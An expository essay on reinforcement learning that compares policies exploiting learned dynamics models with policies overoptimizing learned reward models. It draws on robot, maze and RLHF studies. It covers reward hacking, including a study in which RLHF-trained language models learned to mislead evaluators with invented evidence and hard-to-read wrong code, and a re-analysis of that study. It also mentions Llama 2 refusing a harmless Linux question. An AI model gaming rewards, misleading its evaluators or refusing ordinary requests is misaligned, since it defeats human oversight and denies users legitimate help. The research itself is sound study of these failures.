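# Where the Analogy Between Dynamics-Model Exploitation and Reward-Model Overoptimization Breaks Down

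## How a policy exploits a learned dynamics model or a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Trials are limited because a robot can break and a person can grade only so many of a chatbot's answers in a day. Engineers therefore often train the program against a neural network that imitates whatever is too slow or too expensive to consult at every step. This network may be a dynamics model, also called a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next, or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an outcome.

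Learned dynamics models and learned reward models are both trained on limited data, so both make errors. A policy trained hard enough against either model can end up with behaviour that scores well only because of those errors. Researchers call this model exploitation when the errors are in a dynamics model, and reward overoptimization or, more loosely, reward hacking when they are in a reward model. The two failures look so similar that researchers have applied remedies for one to the other.

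### States, actions and return

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s and the program takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and pays out a reward, which is just a number. The rule behind these moves is the transition function, or the dynamics. The rule by which the program picks its actions is its policy, usually a neural network too. A policy's return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

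return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is ten in this case.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop for training a policy with a dynamics model. The policy acts in the real environment, and the computer records each state, action and next state. Engineers then fit the dynamics model to those records, typically by maximizing the probability it gives to the next states that occurred. Next, the policy trains inside the model. It picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the following step. *A Tutorial on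 World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the result as a self-contained simulation, and one such run is usually called an imagined rollout. Training updates the policy to raise its return in these rollouts, and then the loop starts again in the real environment.

In the simplest case, a programmer writes the reward formula and only the dynamics are learned. However, *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that model-based reinforcement learning often defines a world model as a learned transition function together with a learned reward predictor. Such a model can be wrong about both the dynamics and the reward, so it is worth checking which part an error came from.

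Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that made reward models common. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score, and training minimizes

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)),

which shrinks as the score of the chosen response pulls ahead of the other. A language model, which is now the policy, writes fresh responses; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, point out how little is left here of the original setting. The whole response counts as a single action, the discount factor is 1, and nothing follows. There are no dynamics to get wrong either, because adding a word to a text simply gives the text with that word added.

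### A robot in a maze

Suppose, for example, that a robot in a small maze gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The shortest real route takes 7 steps. The reward comes with the seventh action, so the return is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

In case A, the reward rule is correct because it checks the robot's coordinates against the goal's, but the dynamics model is wrong about one wall. Its training data contain hardly any collisions with that wall, and it predicts that a robot pushing against it comes out on the other side. In imagined rollouts, this shortcut reaches the goal in 3 steps, for a return of 0.9², or 0.81, so training moves the policy to the shortcut. In the real maze, the robot drives into the wall and stays there, for a return of 0.

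In case B, the dynamics model predicts every wall correctly, but the reward now comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of camera images. The reward model identifies the goal by a coloured marker. Three steps from the start, a polished panel reflects that marker, and the reward model scores the reflection as the goal. The predicted return is again 0.81. The robot drives to the panel, as the dynamics model predicted, but has not reached the goal.

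Case A is plausible because a dynamics model has to learn about walls, as it does everything else. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network on recordings of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The network had to learn from the recordings alone that the side walls of the room stop the player.

The two failures look the same on paper, with a predicted return of 0.81 and an actual return of 0, and they arise for the same reason. A predicted return is the real return plus an error, and an optimizer can increase the sum by increasing either part. Suppose ten routes each have a real return of 0.5, and each prediction is independently off by 0.1, equally likely to be too high or too low. The predictions are right on average, but the optimizer picks the route with the highest one. Unless all ten predictions are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance,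 that route has a predicted return of 0.6. This overestimate grows as the optimizer searches more routes and as the errors vary more between routes.

Training also moves a policy towards model errors that favour it. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain why the ordinary defences against overfitting are not enough. Testing a model on held-out data shows how well it predicts in situations like those in its training data, but policy optimization pushes the policy towards situations where data are scarce and the predictions can be wrong in its favour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, makes nearly the same argument about reward models. The reward model learns from one distribution of responses, but the optimized policy produces another, and good accuracy on the first does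 not guarantee good accuracy on the second.

Outside mazes, policies also exploit reward-model errors, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists excessive verbosity and deferential formatting among the features they learn to inflate. Lambert and Calandra cite another example as a sign of a flawed RLHF process: the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. This well-known refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his later book on RLHF, Lambert warns against blaming such refusals on the training method, because the developers' data guidelines and the instructions supplied at deployment also shaped them.

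In both settings, the warning sign is that the predicted score keeps rising during training while the real score stalls, or improves at first and then falls.

### How "model exploitation" got its name

The phrase has no single origin, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which traces its history. Control engineers knew about the problem long before they used this name for it; an older term was "model bias". *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) gives a clear example from a simulated task, moving a cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. A planner that treated its learned model as accurate, with only 50 data points behind it, succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data. A planner that allowed for the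 model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units with the same 50 points. "Exploiting" in Schneider's title refers to the designer's use of uncertainty estimates, not to a policy exploiting the model's errors.

The term had its modern sense by 2018, when Kurutach and colleagues described policies that exploit regions where the model had too little data. In the same year, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside their model of the fireball game, with survival time as the reward. The policy found ways to survive that don't work in the real game. In some rollouts, its movements kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting. In others, they put out fireballs that had begun to form.

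Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, the policy survived an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where a policy acting at random lasted 210. They also report that at this setting the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy would therefore have scored well there without having to find an error to exploit. The score was still worthless, but the vanishing fireballs are better evidence of a policy seeking errors out. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy no longer did worse in the real game, surviving 1,092 steps there and 918 in the model.

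In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) found little "model exploitation", a problem that several groups had raised. They trained policies on very short imagined rollouts that started from real recorded states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the model's predicted returns correlated highly with returns in the real environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. So an imperfect model makes exploitation possible, but how much occurs depends on how the policy uses the model.

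### Objective mismatch, and the plan to borrow its remedies

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on both dynamics models and reward models, calls simulator exploitation "a dual of over-optimization" in the subtitle of *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a post on his newsletter, Interconnects. It is easy to read too much into the phrase, because the post never defines the duality and its main example is a simulated cheetah that moved in a flashy way by exploiting a hand-built physics simulator, not a learned model. Lambert wrote the post to warn people rather than to offer remedies. He was concerned about releasing reinforcement learning into digital systems such as recommendation feeds, where feedback is fast and there is no slow physical machinery to limit the damage.

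The more important link is objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) coined the term for optimizing one quantity in the hope that another will improve too. Engineers train a dynamics model to predict the next state accurately, but they want it to produce a policy with a high return. In the maze, a model could predict 9,999 out of 10,000 transitions correctly and make its one mistake at the wall that matters most for the return.

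Their experiments tested whether accuracy and reward go together. Across 1,000 models of a cart-and-pole task and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah, better predictions went with higher reward when the test data came from expert runs, but this relationship broke down as the data covered more of the state space. In another test, they took a cart-and-pole model with which the controller earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting accuracy. The reward fell to 98 while the accuracy score rose slightly. This search proves that a model that leads to low reward can have nearly the same parameters as one that leads to high reward. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, and the thousands of ordinarily trained models are better evidence for that.

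Exploitation requires a model error in the policy's favour, such as the phantom shortcut. Mismatch also includes errors that don't favour the policy. For example, if the maze model wrongly put a wall across the real 7-step route, the robot would take a detour and do worse than it could, but the model's predicted return for the detour would be correct.

In *The Alignment Ceiling* Lambert and Calandra carried objective mismatch over to RLHF, and here the purpose was explicitly to borrow. Developers train the reward model to agree with human choices, where it typically reaches 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. They train the policy to raise the reward model's score. They then evaluate the finished chatbot with yet other tests, and nothing ensures that success at one stage means success at the next. For the reward model, Lambert and Calandra proposed techniques that had helped with dynamics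 models:

- ensembles, meaning several models trained for the same job, whose disagreement serves as a sign of uncertainty;
- probabilistic loss functions, with which a model learns to predict a spread of outcomes instead of a single one;
- calibration, so that a stated probability of 70% turns out right about 70% of the time.

Lambert and Calandra also wrote that many of the solutions "will not apply directly", because model-based reinforcement learning has a true reward from the environment and RLHF does not. Wei and colleagues' survey, which Lambert and Calandra cite as a further source of solutions, sorts 46 papers into four families. Distribution correction adjusts for the difference between the data a model learned from and the situations the policy now meets. Control-as-inference derives the training of model and policy from one probabilistic objective. Value equivalence requires only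 that the model lead to the same estimates of return as the real environment. Differentiable planning adjusts the model directly so that plans made with it earn more reward. The last two use the task's reward to steer the dynamics model. Doing the same with a reward model would be circular, because the reward is what is in doubt.

Ensembles had already been tried on reward models when Lambert and Calandra wrote, and they cited experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimization and others in which ensembles failed to eliminate it. Progress since then has been piecemeal. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) resembles distribution correction, though it uses terms from statistics. It treats overoptimization as a consequence of the policy drifting away from the responses on which the reward model was trained, and shows that when the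 reward model cannot fit human judgment everywhere, even unlimited data may not lead RLHF to the best policy. Lambert has become less hopeful. In *Over Optimization*, he lists ensembles and modified optimizers as ways to reduce the problem, but calls it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model.

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) calls objective mismatch a fundamental challenge for world models, where the concern began. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the concern to the simulated humans that engineers use to train robots.

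Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, borrowed in the other direction, applying the outcome-trained reward model from language-model training to robot navigation. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with twelve obstacles, some of them moving. With a planner that considered only the distance to the goal, it collided in 26% of runs. Penalizing routes on which an ensemble of dynamics models disagreed, a standard precaution in the field, raised the collision rate to 34%. Penalizing routes that a small network, trained on past collisions, rated as dangerous lowered it to 14%. The comparison is a little unfair to the ensemble, because it measured uncertainty about the next state, and only the small network had any information about collisions. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and failure is abrupt. Still, it shows that a precaution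 can backfire even in its own field if it tracks a quantity other than the one that causes the harm.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is the most explicit statement of the analogy so far. It defines model exploitation by taking an existing definition of reward hacking and replacing reward functions with dynamics models, but finds that the proofs for reward hacking no longer work after this change. An engineer therefore cannot infer from the resemblance between the phantom shortcut and the reflected marker, however close, which checks, theorems and remedies developed for one failure still work on the other.

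## Measuring the dynamics error by running the policy

In both maze cases, the robot has a predicted return of 0.81 and a real return of 0, so these two numbers can't show which model needs fixing. Scoring a recording of the real run with the reward model can help.

### Splitting the gap in two

Write J(T, R) for a policy's average return when the environment follows the dynamics T and the rewards follow the rule R. Let T and R be the true dynamics and reward, and T̂ and R̂ the learned ones. Training predicts a return of J(T̂, R̂), but the policy really earns J(T, R). The gap splits into two brackets:

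J(T̂, R̂) − J(T, R) = [J(T̂, R̂) − J(T, R̂)] + [J(T, R̂) − J(T, R)]

The equation always holds because J(T, R̂) cancels out. The first bracket is the dynamics gap, since its two terms use the same reward model and differ only in whether the dynamics are learned or true. The second bracket is the reward gap, since both of its terms use the true dynamics and differ only in the reward.

An engineer can measure the dynamics gap without new human judgments by running the policy in the real environment, scoring the recording with the reward model, and subtracting that score from the predicted return. Measuring the reward gap also requires the true reward, and if that is a human judgment, someone has to supply it.

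| | J(T̂, R̂) | J(T, R̂) | J(T, R) | Dynamics gap | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: phantom shortcut | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Case B: reflected marker | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Case C: reflected marker behind the phantom shortcut | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

In case A, the reward rule is correct, so the whole gap between the prediction and the score comes from the dynamics model. In case B, the reward model scores the reflection as the goal in the real run too, so the prediction and the score agree, and more runs would not change that.

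Case C is new. Here the polished panel stands behind the wall that the dynamics model gets wrong. The imagined robot passes through the wall and collects its reward at the reflection, while the real robot is stuck. The split puts the full 0.81 down to the dynamics, but only because of the order of substitution. Suppose the engineer puts in the true reward first and the true dynamics afterwards:

J(T̂, R̂) − J(T, R) = [J(T̂, R̂) − J(T̂, R)] + [J(T̂, R) − J(T, R)]

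The imagined robot ends up at the panel, which is not the goal, so J(T̂, R) is 0. Now the full 0.81 counts as reward error and none as dynamics error. Neither account is wrong, because correcting either mistake would have removed the predicted reward.

The original order is more convenient because computing its middle term requires only a real run and the reward model. But the reward gap can be 0 even when the reward model is wrong, because the real robot may never have got as far as the reward model's mistake. Once the engineer has corrected the wall, a newly trained policy may find another way to the panel, so both gaps are worth measuring again after each repair.

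A chatbot that answers a single prompt has no dynamics to get wrong, so the dynamics gap is 0 for every policy and only the reward gap remains.

### Finding the step where prediction and reality part

The size of the dynamics gap shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but not where. To find the place, an engineer can work through the following steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment and log each state, action and next state.
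2. Compute the one-step error: give the dynamics model each logged state and action, and compare its prediction with the logged next state.
3. Compute the multi-step error: give the model only the first logged state and the logged actions, feed each prediction back in as the next input, and compare the results with the log.
4. Let the policy act inside the model from the same starting states, and compare its success rate there with its real one, using the same reward model for both.
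5. Where an imagined run succeeds and the real one fails, find the first step at which they differ by more than the noise in the sensors.

In case A, suppose the robot meets the wall on its second step. The imagined and real positions agree after the first step. After the second, the model predicts that the robot is on the far side of the wall, while the log shows it still in front. The positions also differ after the third step, but this isn't evidence of another error because the model started that step from the wrong position. If the environment is partly random, two real runs with the same actions will differ, so it takes several repeats to distinguish a model error from chance.

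These checks need no human labels, because the robot's sensors record each next state. A run of 240 steps therefore provides 240 predictions that can be compared with what happened. Checking a reward model still requires human labels, because no sensor records what a person would think of the run.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a multi-step check on a real robot arm with tasks such as stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping snacks. Their world model generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. They gave it a real starting frame and five seconds of recorded actions, then compared the outcome in the generated clip with the real outcome. They did this for 50 clips in which the arm interacted with an object, 30 that had ended in success and 20 in failure.

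When a model was fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, its clips showed success for 11 of the 20 runs that failed and failure for only 2 of the 30 that succeeded. Most of its errors therefore favoured the policy, and its clips implied a success rate of 78% when the real one was 60%. After further training on the policy's own runs, its clips showed success for only 1 of the 20 failed runs and failure for 4 of the 30 successful ones, so the implied success rate was slightly too low, at 54%.

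Even if the labels take no extra work, people have to reset the scene and watch the robot, as Guo and colleagues note. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needed 600 physical trials to compare three policies on four tasks, with an operator putting the objects back before each trial. Small numbers of runs also limit what the comparison can detect. With 50 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a dynamics gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

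Replaying recorded actions can miss exploitation of the model, because the policy chose those actions while looking at the real scene, whereas a policy that exploits the model chooses its actions while looking at imagined frames. Researchers can test for this by also taking actions from imagined rollouts and carrying them out for real. Liu and colleagues did this with LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, in place of the real world. A simulator can restore a starting state exactly, and LIBERO reports for certain whether the task succeeded.

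They replayed 4,608 imagined trajectories and compared the imagined rewards with the simulator's results, using a score on which 100% means perfect agreement. For their base world model, agreement rose from 63% at the start of policy training to 80% after 50 rounds. One would expect agreement to fall if the policy had been drifting steadily into the model's errors. The rise is only weak evidence against such drift, however, because the score also changes with the mix of successes and failures.

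Step 4 can reveal problems that matter even to someone who only wants to choose between policies. One policy that Liu and colleagues tested succeeded in 42% of simulator trials, but the base world model predicted 58%. The model overestimated weak policies the most, so weak and strong policies looked more alike than they were.

When states are coordinates, the prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual values. Error is harder to measure in video, because a missed grasp may change only a few pixels. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), describes how roboticists now use video models as simulators for both training and evaluation, and warns that realistic video is of little use for control if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions.

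Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tested how well different measures identify bad predictions. People marked 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated, meaning that they did not match what really happened. A good measure should rate a hallucinated clip as worse than a sound one. Measures that compared the content, depth or motion of generated and recorded frames did so for about 90% of such pairs. A measure of image quality alone did so for 31%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the sharper-looking clips were, if anything, more likely to be hallucinated.

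Chen and colleagues also trained a network to predict these errors from the generated clip and the actions, without seeing the real frames. It ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, but with only 50 clips, its lead over the better measures could be due to chance. The network still depended on real runs because its training labels came from comparing generated clips with recordings of the same actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) likewise evaluates its three warning signals against the error in actual rollouts.

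Sometimes a dynamics model is too inaccurate to train a policy in. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a robot-learning method that trains policies inside a world model. The researchers decided that the predictions of one model, A2World, were too inaccurate for this, so they used the model only to rehearse earlier tasks, without reward.

### Where real runs cannot settle the matter

Unlike reward models, dynamics models can in principle be checked against reality, but new runs may not be available for the check. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old records cannot simply try it on patients. The records contain the real outcomes of treatments that doctors chose, but they provide little evidence about the treatments the new policy would choose, which are the ones needed to measure its dynamics gap.

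Even where new runs are possible, they reveal only errors in the states they reach. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Small changes in the situation can also matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues had a robot arm put a bowl on a plate. With the bowl in its usual area, the policy succeeded in 17 of 25 simulator runs (68%), and the base world model predicted 60%. When they moved the bowl by about 8 centimetres, the policy failed all 25 runs, but the model predicted 36% success. An engineer who had tested only the usual positions would have concluded that the model slightly underestimated the success rate.

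Hidden variables, the parts of the state that the sensors don't record, cause a different problem. When a gripper closes, its fingers can hide the point of contact, and whether the grasp held becomes clear only during the lift a moment later. As the survey *World Models* explains, the model then has to infer the state from the history of observations and actions. A wrong prediction may mean that the model has learned the wrong dynamics, or that its input didn't contain the information needed to predict the outcome. Giving the model a longer history sometimes distinguishes these cases, because if the error disappears, the missing information was in the past observations.

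The dynamics error is even harder to measure for simulated people. A log shows what a person did next, so here too no one has to label the data, but an engineer cannot return the same person to the same state of mind to see how they would have reacted to something else. *World Models* lists three fundamental bottlenecks for models of business and finance that seem to apply to models of people generally: behaviour changes over time, several explanations fit the same data, and a forecast can influence the people it is about. If the simulated person also rates the robot or chatbot, the next "state" includes a human judgment, so measuring even the dynamics gap requires human ratings.

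### When the test run is itself the accident

So far, a failed run has only wasted time. If a robot works beside people, the run that reveals the error may also injure someone. Errors in a reward model for text are safer to discover, because a chatbot's bad answer can stay in a test log where it harms nobody. This is no longer true once the chatbot can send emails or run commands.

Safe reinforcement learning deals with this by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. For example, a collision might have a cost of 1. The policy's expected total cost must stay within a budget. Many methods meet the budget only after training. In two recent ETH Zurich papers with overlapping authors, the policy must meet it in every training episode, while the dynamics are still uncertain.

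Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep a collection of possible dynamics models instead of a single best guess. They accept a policy only if its predicted cost stays within the budget, minus a safety margin, under every model in the collection. The true dynamics are probably not in the collection, but one member needs to be close to them. If each model independently has a probability p of being close, then the number of models M needed for at least one close model, with probability 1 − δ, is

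M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 299 models. The worst-case theory can require far more, although Vignola and colleagues found that many fewer were enough in practice.

They measured violations throughout learning on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. Their method met the budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it on both tasks. They also tested a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions a second and had to steer around a pile of tyres. They measured safety on this task by the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over three training runs, the full method improved on the starting policy and remained safe, while the average-only version lost more energy in collisions during training.

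*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy as a fallback. Before each action, the computer adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the robot took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. The estimate is higher where the dynamics model is less certain. If the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the estimate is 5, the total of 11 is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over at once. The policy being trained can still try dangerous actions in imagined rollouts, where they do no damage.

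Both methods come with proofs that, with high probability, the policy meets the budget in every episode. But the proofs assume that the engineer already has a safe starting policy and that the model's uncertainty range includes the true dynamics. The second assumption is a claim about the size of the dynamics error, which the engineer was running the policy to measure. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge. For the race car, they got that knowledge from earlier real drives.

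The budget also applies to the expected cost, not to each run. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the policy is allowed to crash in one run out of ten. That may be acceptable for a toy car hitting tyres, but not for irreversible harm. Constraints on each state would suit such cases better, but Vignola and colleagues leave them to future work.

*SafeDojo* (2026) presents a way to avoid dangerous real-world exploration by learning signals of both progress and danger from imagined trajectories. If those trajectories misrepresent what is dangerous, the error will not show up during training, and the first real test comes when the robot starts work.

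### When a learned classifier judges the imagined frames

A world model that generates video does not output whether the robot has completed its task. Many systems therefore add a success classifier, a second network that takes the generated frames as input and outputs the reward. *WMPO* (2025) trains the classifier on clips of real attempts and then applies it to imagined ones. An imagined run counts as a success if any clip in it scores above a threshold. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classifier on single predicted frames, and reports that success in the world model kept rising while real success lagged behind.

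The rule that any one clip can pass the whole run gives the classifier many chances to pass a failed run by mistake. If a failed run has 45 clips and each has an independent 1% chance of a false pass, the run has a 36% chance of passing. Real clips overlap, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues, who use 45 clips per run on one set of tasks, average the two highest scores instead.

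When actions that succeed in imagination fail in reality, the error may come from either the dynamics model or the classifier. To find out which, the engineer executes those actions on the real system, runs the classifier on the real video, and asks a person to watch the generated one.

| Classifier on the real video | Person watching the generated video | Source of the false success |
|---|---|---|
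| Failure | Sees a success | The world model generated an outcome that did not happen |
| Failure | Sees a failure | The classifier misread the generated frames |
| Success | Sees a failure | The classifier accepts this failure in both videos |
| Success | Sees a success | Both networks are wrong |

The two-bracket split requires only the classifier's output on the real video, which puts the top two rows in the dynamics gap and the bottom two in the reward gap. The person is needed to separate the top two rows, because a classifier trained on real video may fail on slightly blurred or distorted frames even when the world model gets the physics right.

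The runs with the displaced bowl show how to apply this. The world model and classifier together predicted a success rate of 36%, and the true rate was 0. Liu and colleagues had also tested the classifier by itself on 500 simulator videos. It missed 8 of 276 successes and passed 24 of 224 failures, so it estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%. Since all 25 runs with the displaced bowl failed, the classifier's share of the 36-point error should be estimated from its 11% rate of passing failures, not from that 3-point difference. That leaves about 25 points for the dynamics gap.

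The dynamics share may be even larger. With a better-trained world model, the same classifier passed only 1 of the 25 imagined runs, which suggests it was not especially lenient in this situation. Running the classifier on the 25 real failures would replace the estimate with a measurement and take almost no extra work.

Success rates can also hide errors that cancel out. Guo and colleagues used a general vision-language model as their classifier and compared its plain yes-or-no answers with human labels on 40 trajectories. The model counted 23 successes and the people counted 22, even though the model had passed 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. They then required the model to give "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false passes.

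Their figures allow a rough calculation of how the two kinds of error combine. Take an attempt that would fail in reality. The world model trained on expert demonstrations shows it as a success with probability 11/20, and the yes-or-no classifier accepts 15/22 of successes and 8/18 of failures. If the errors are independent, and the classifier reads generated video as well as real video, the chance of a false success is

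11/20 × 15/22 + 9/20 × 8/18 = 57.5%

With the improved world model, which shows a false success in only 1 of 20 failures, the chance is still about 46%, because the classifier passes so many of the failures that the model now depicts correctly. A perfect classifier with the original world model would leave it at 55%. Fixing both would reduce it to 5%. The samples are small, but engineers who repair only one of the two networks and see little improvement may still have repaired it successfully.

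## Checking a reward model against human judgment

The human judgments needed to measure the reward gap depend on who is judging, how much time they have and what they can see. In case B, someone glancing at the camera image might mistake the reflection for the goal, as the reward model did, but someone who walked over to the panel would not.

### Three layers of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

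- R_train is the score that the policy trains on, usually the output of a reward model.
- R_human is the judgment people give under ordinary conditions, with limited time and attention.
- R* is what the developers really want. In practice, the closest approximation is the combined verdict of several experts with no time limit.

In the two-bracket split, the true reward R was this last quantity. The reward error now splits further:

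R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The first bracket can be called the fitting gap, since it measures how badly the reward model fits the judgments it is supposed to predict. The second is the judgment gap, the error in those judgments themselves. Suppose the robot has parked at the polished panel, and 1 means "goal reached":

| | Reward model | Person glancing at the image | Person standing at the panel | Fitting gap | Judgment gap |
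|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward model is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The glancing person is wrong too | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, new human labels solve the problem because the raters mark the reflection as not the goal. In the bottom row, hurried raters make the same mistake as the reward model, so training on more of their labels makes the model more confident in it.

Asking several people removes only the errors they make independently. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of misreading an image, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the reflection in the image fools everyone, the majority will always be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He argues that human raters make regular,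 predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their answers will also predict their errors.

A dynamics model also has a fitting gap, because its predictions can differ from the logged next states. Where sensors record the next state, though, there is no equivalent of the judgment gap, because the log records what happened rather than someone's opinion of it. Sensors can still have systematic errors. For example, a robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns will overestimate its progress on a slippery floor. But an engineer can find that error with a tape measure, without having to decide where the robot ought to be.

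To measure both gaps, an engineer needs two sets of labels for the same outputs of the latest policy: one from ordinary raters and one from experts with all the evidence and plenty of time. The expert labels are expensive, so they usually cover only a small sample. Many experiments replace human labels with scores from a larger "gold" reward model. These experiments can measure only a fitting gap, because they define the gold model's score as the truth.

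### What happens when people check the answers

Wen and colleagues measured human approval and correctness on the same outputs, in a study that took about 150 hours of human evaluation. One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output.

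For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two different reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated rater gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human evaluators, close to the correlation between two humans' verdicts (0.63).

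Human evaluators then judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY had three minutes per question. The 10 evaluators for APPS, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
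|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time with two possible answers. They were not being lazy, since on QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

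Evaluators' comments help explain the result. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't easily read them and relied on tests instead. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting model's wrong program for the same problem was easier to recognize as wrong, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

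New human labels would not have fixed this. After the model was trained with the general reward model, evaluators approved 70% of the wrong answers on which the two models were compared. A reward model retrained on their judgments would have learned to score most of those answers as correct.

The study has clear limits. The policies had only 7 billion parameters, the evaluators worked under time pressure and gave only a yes-or-no verdict on correctness, and the reward for code was simulated. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the policy's training, but the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

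In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-analyze the study's code and report a more serious problem. During training, the code cut the QuALITY passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't detect whether its answers are correct, so training can only make the policy more persuasive. When they reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

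Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model (Llama 3.1) and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. To find out which change mattered, they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the policy had learned so little because text was missing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

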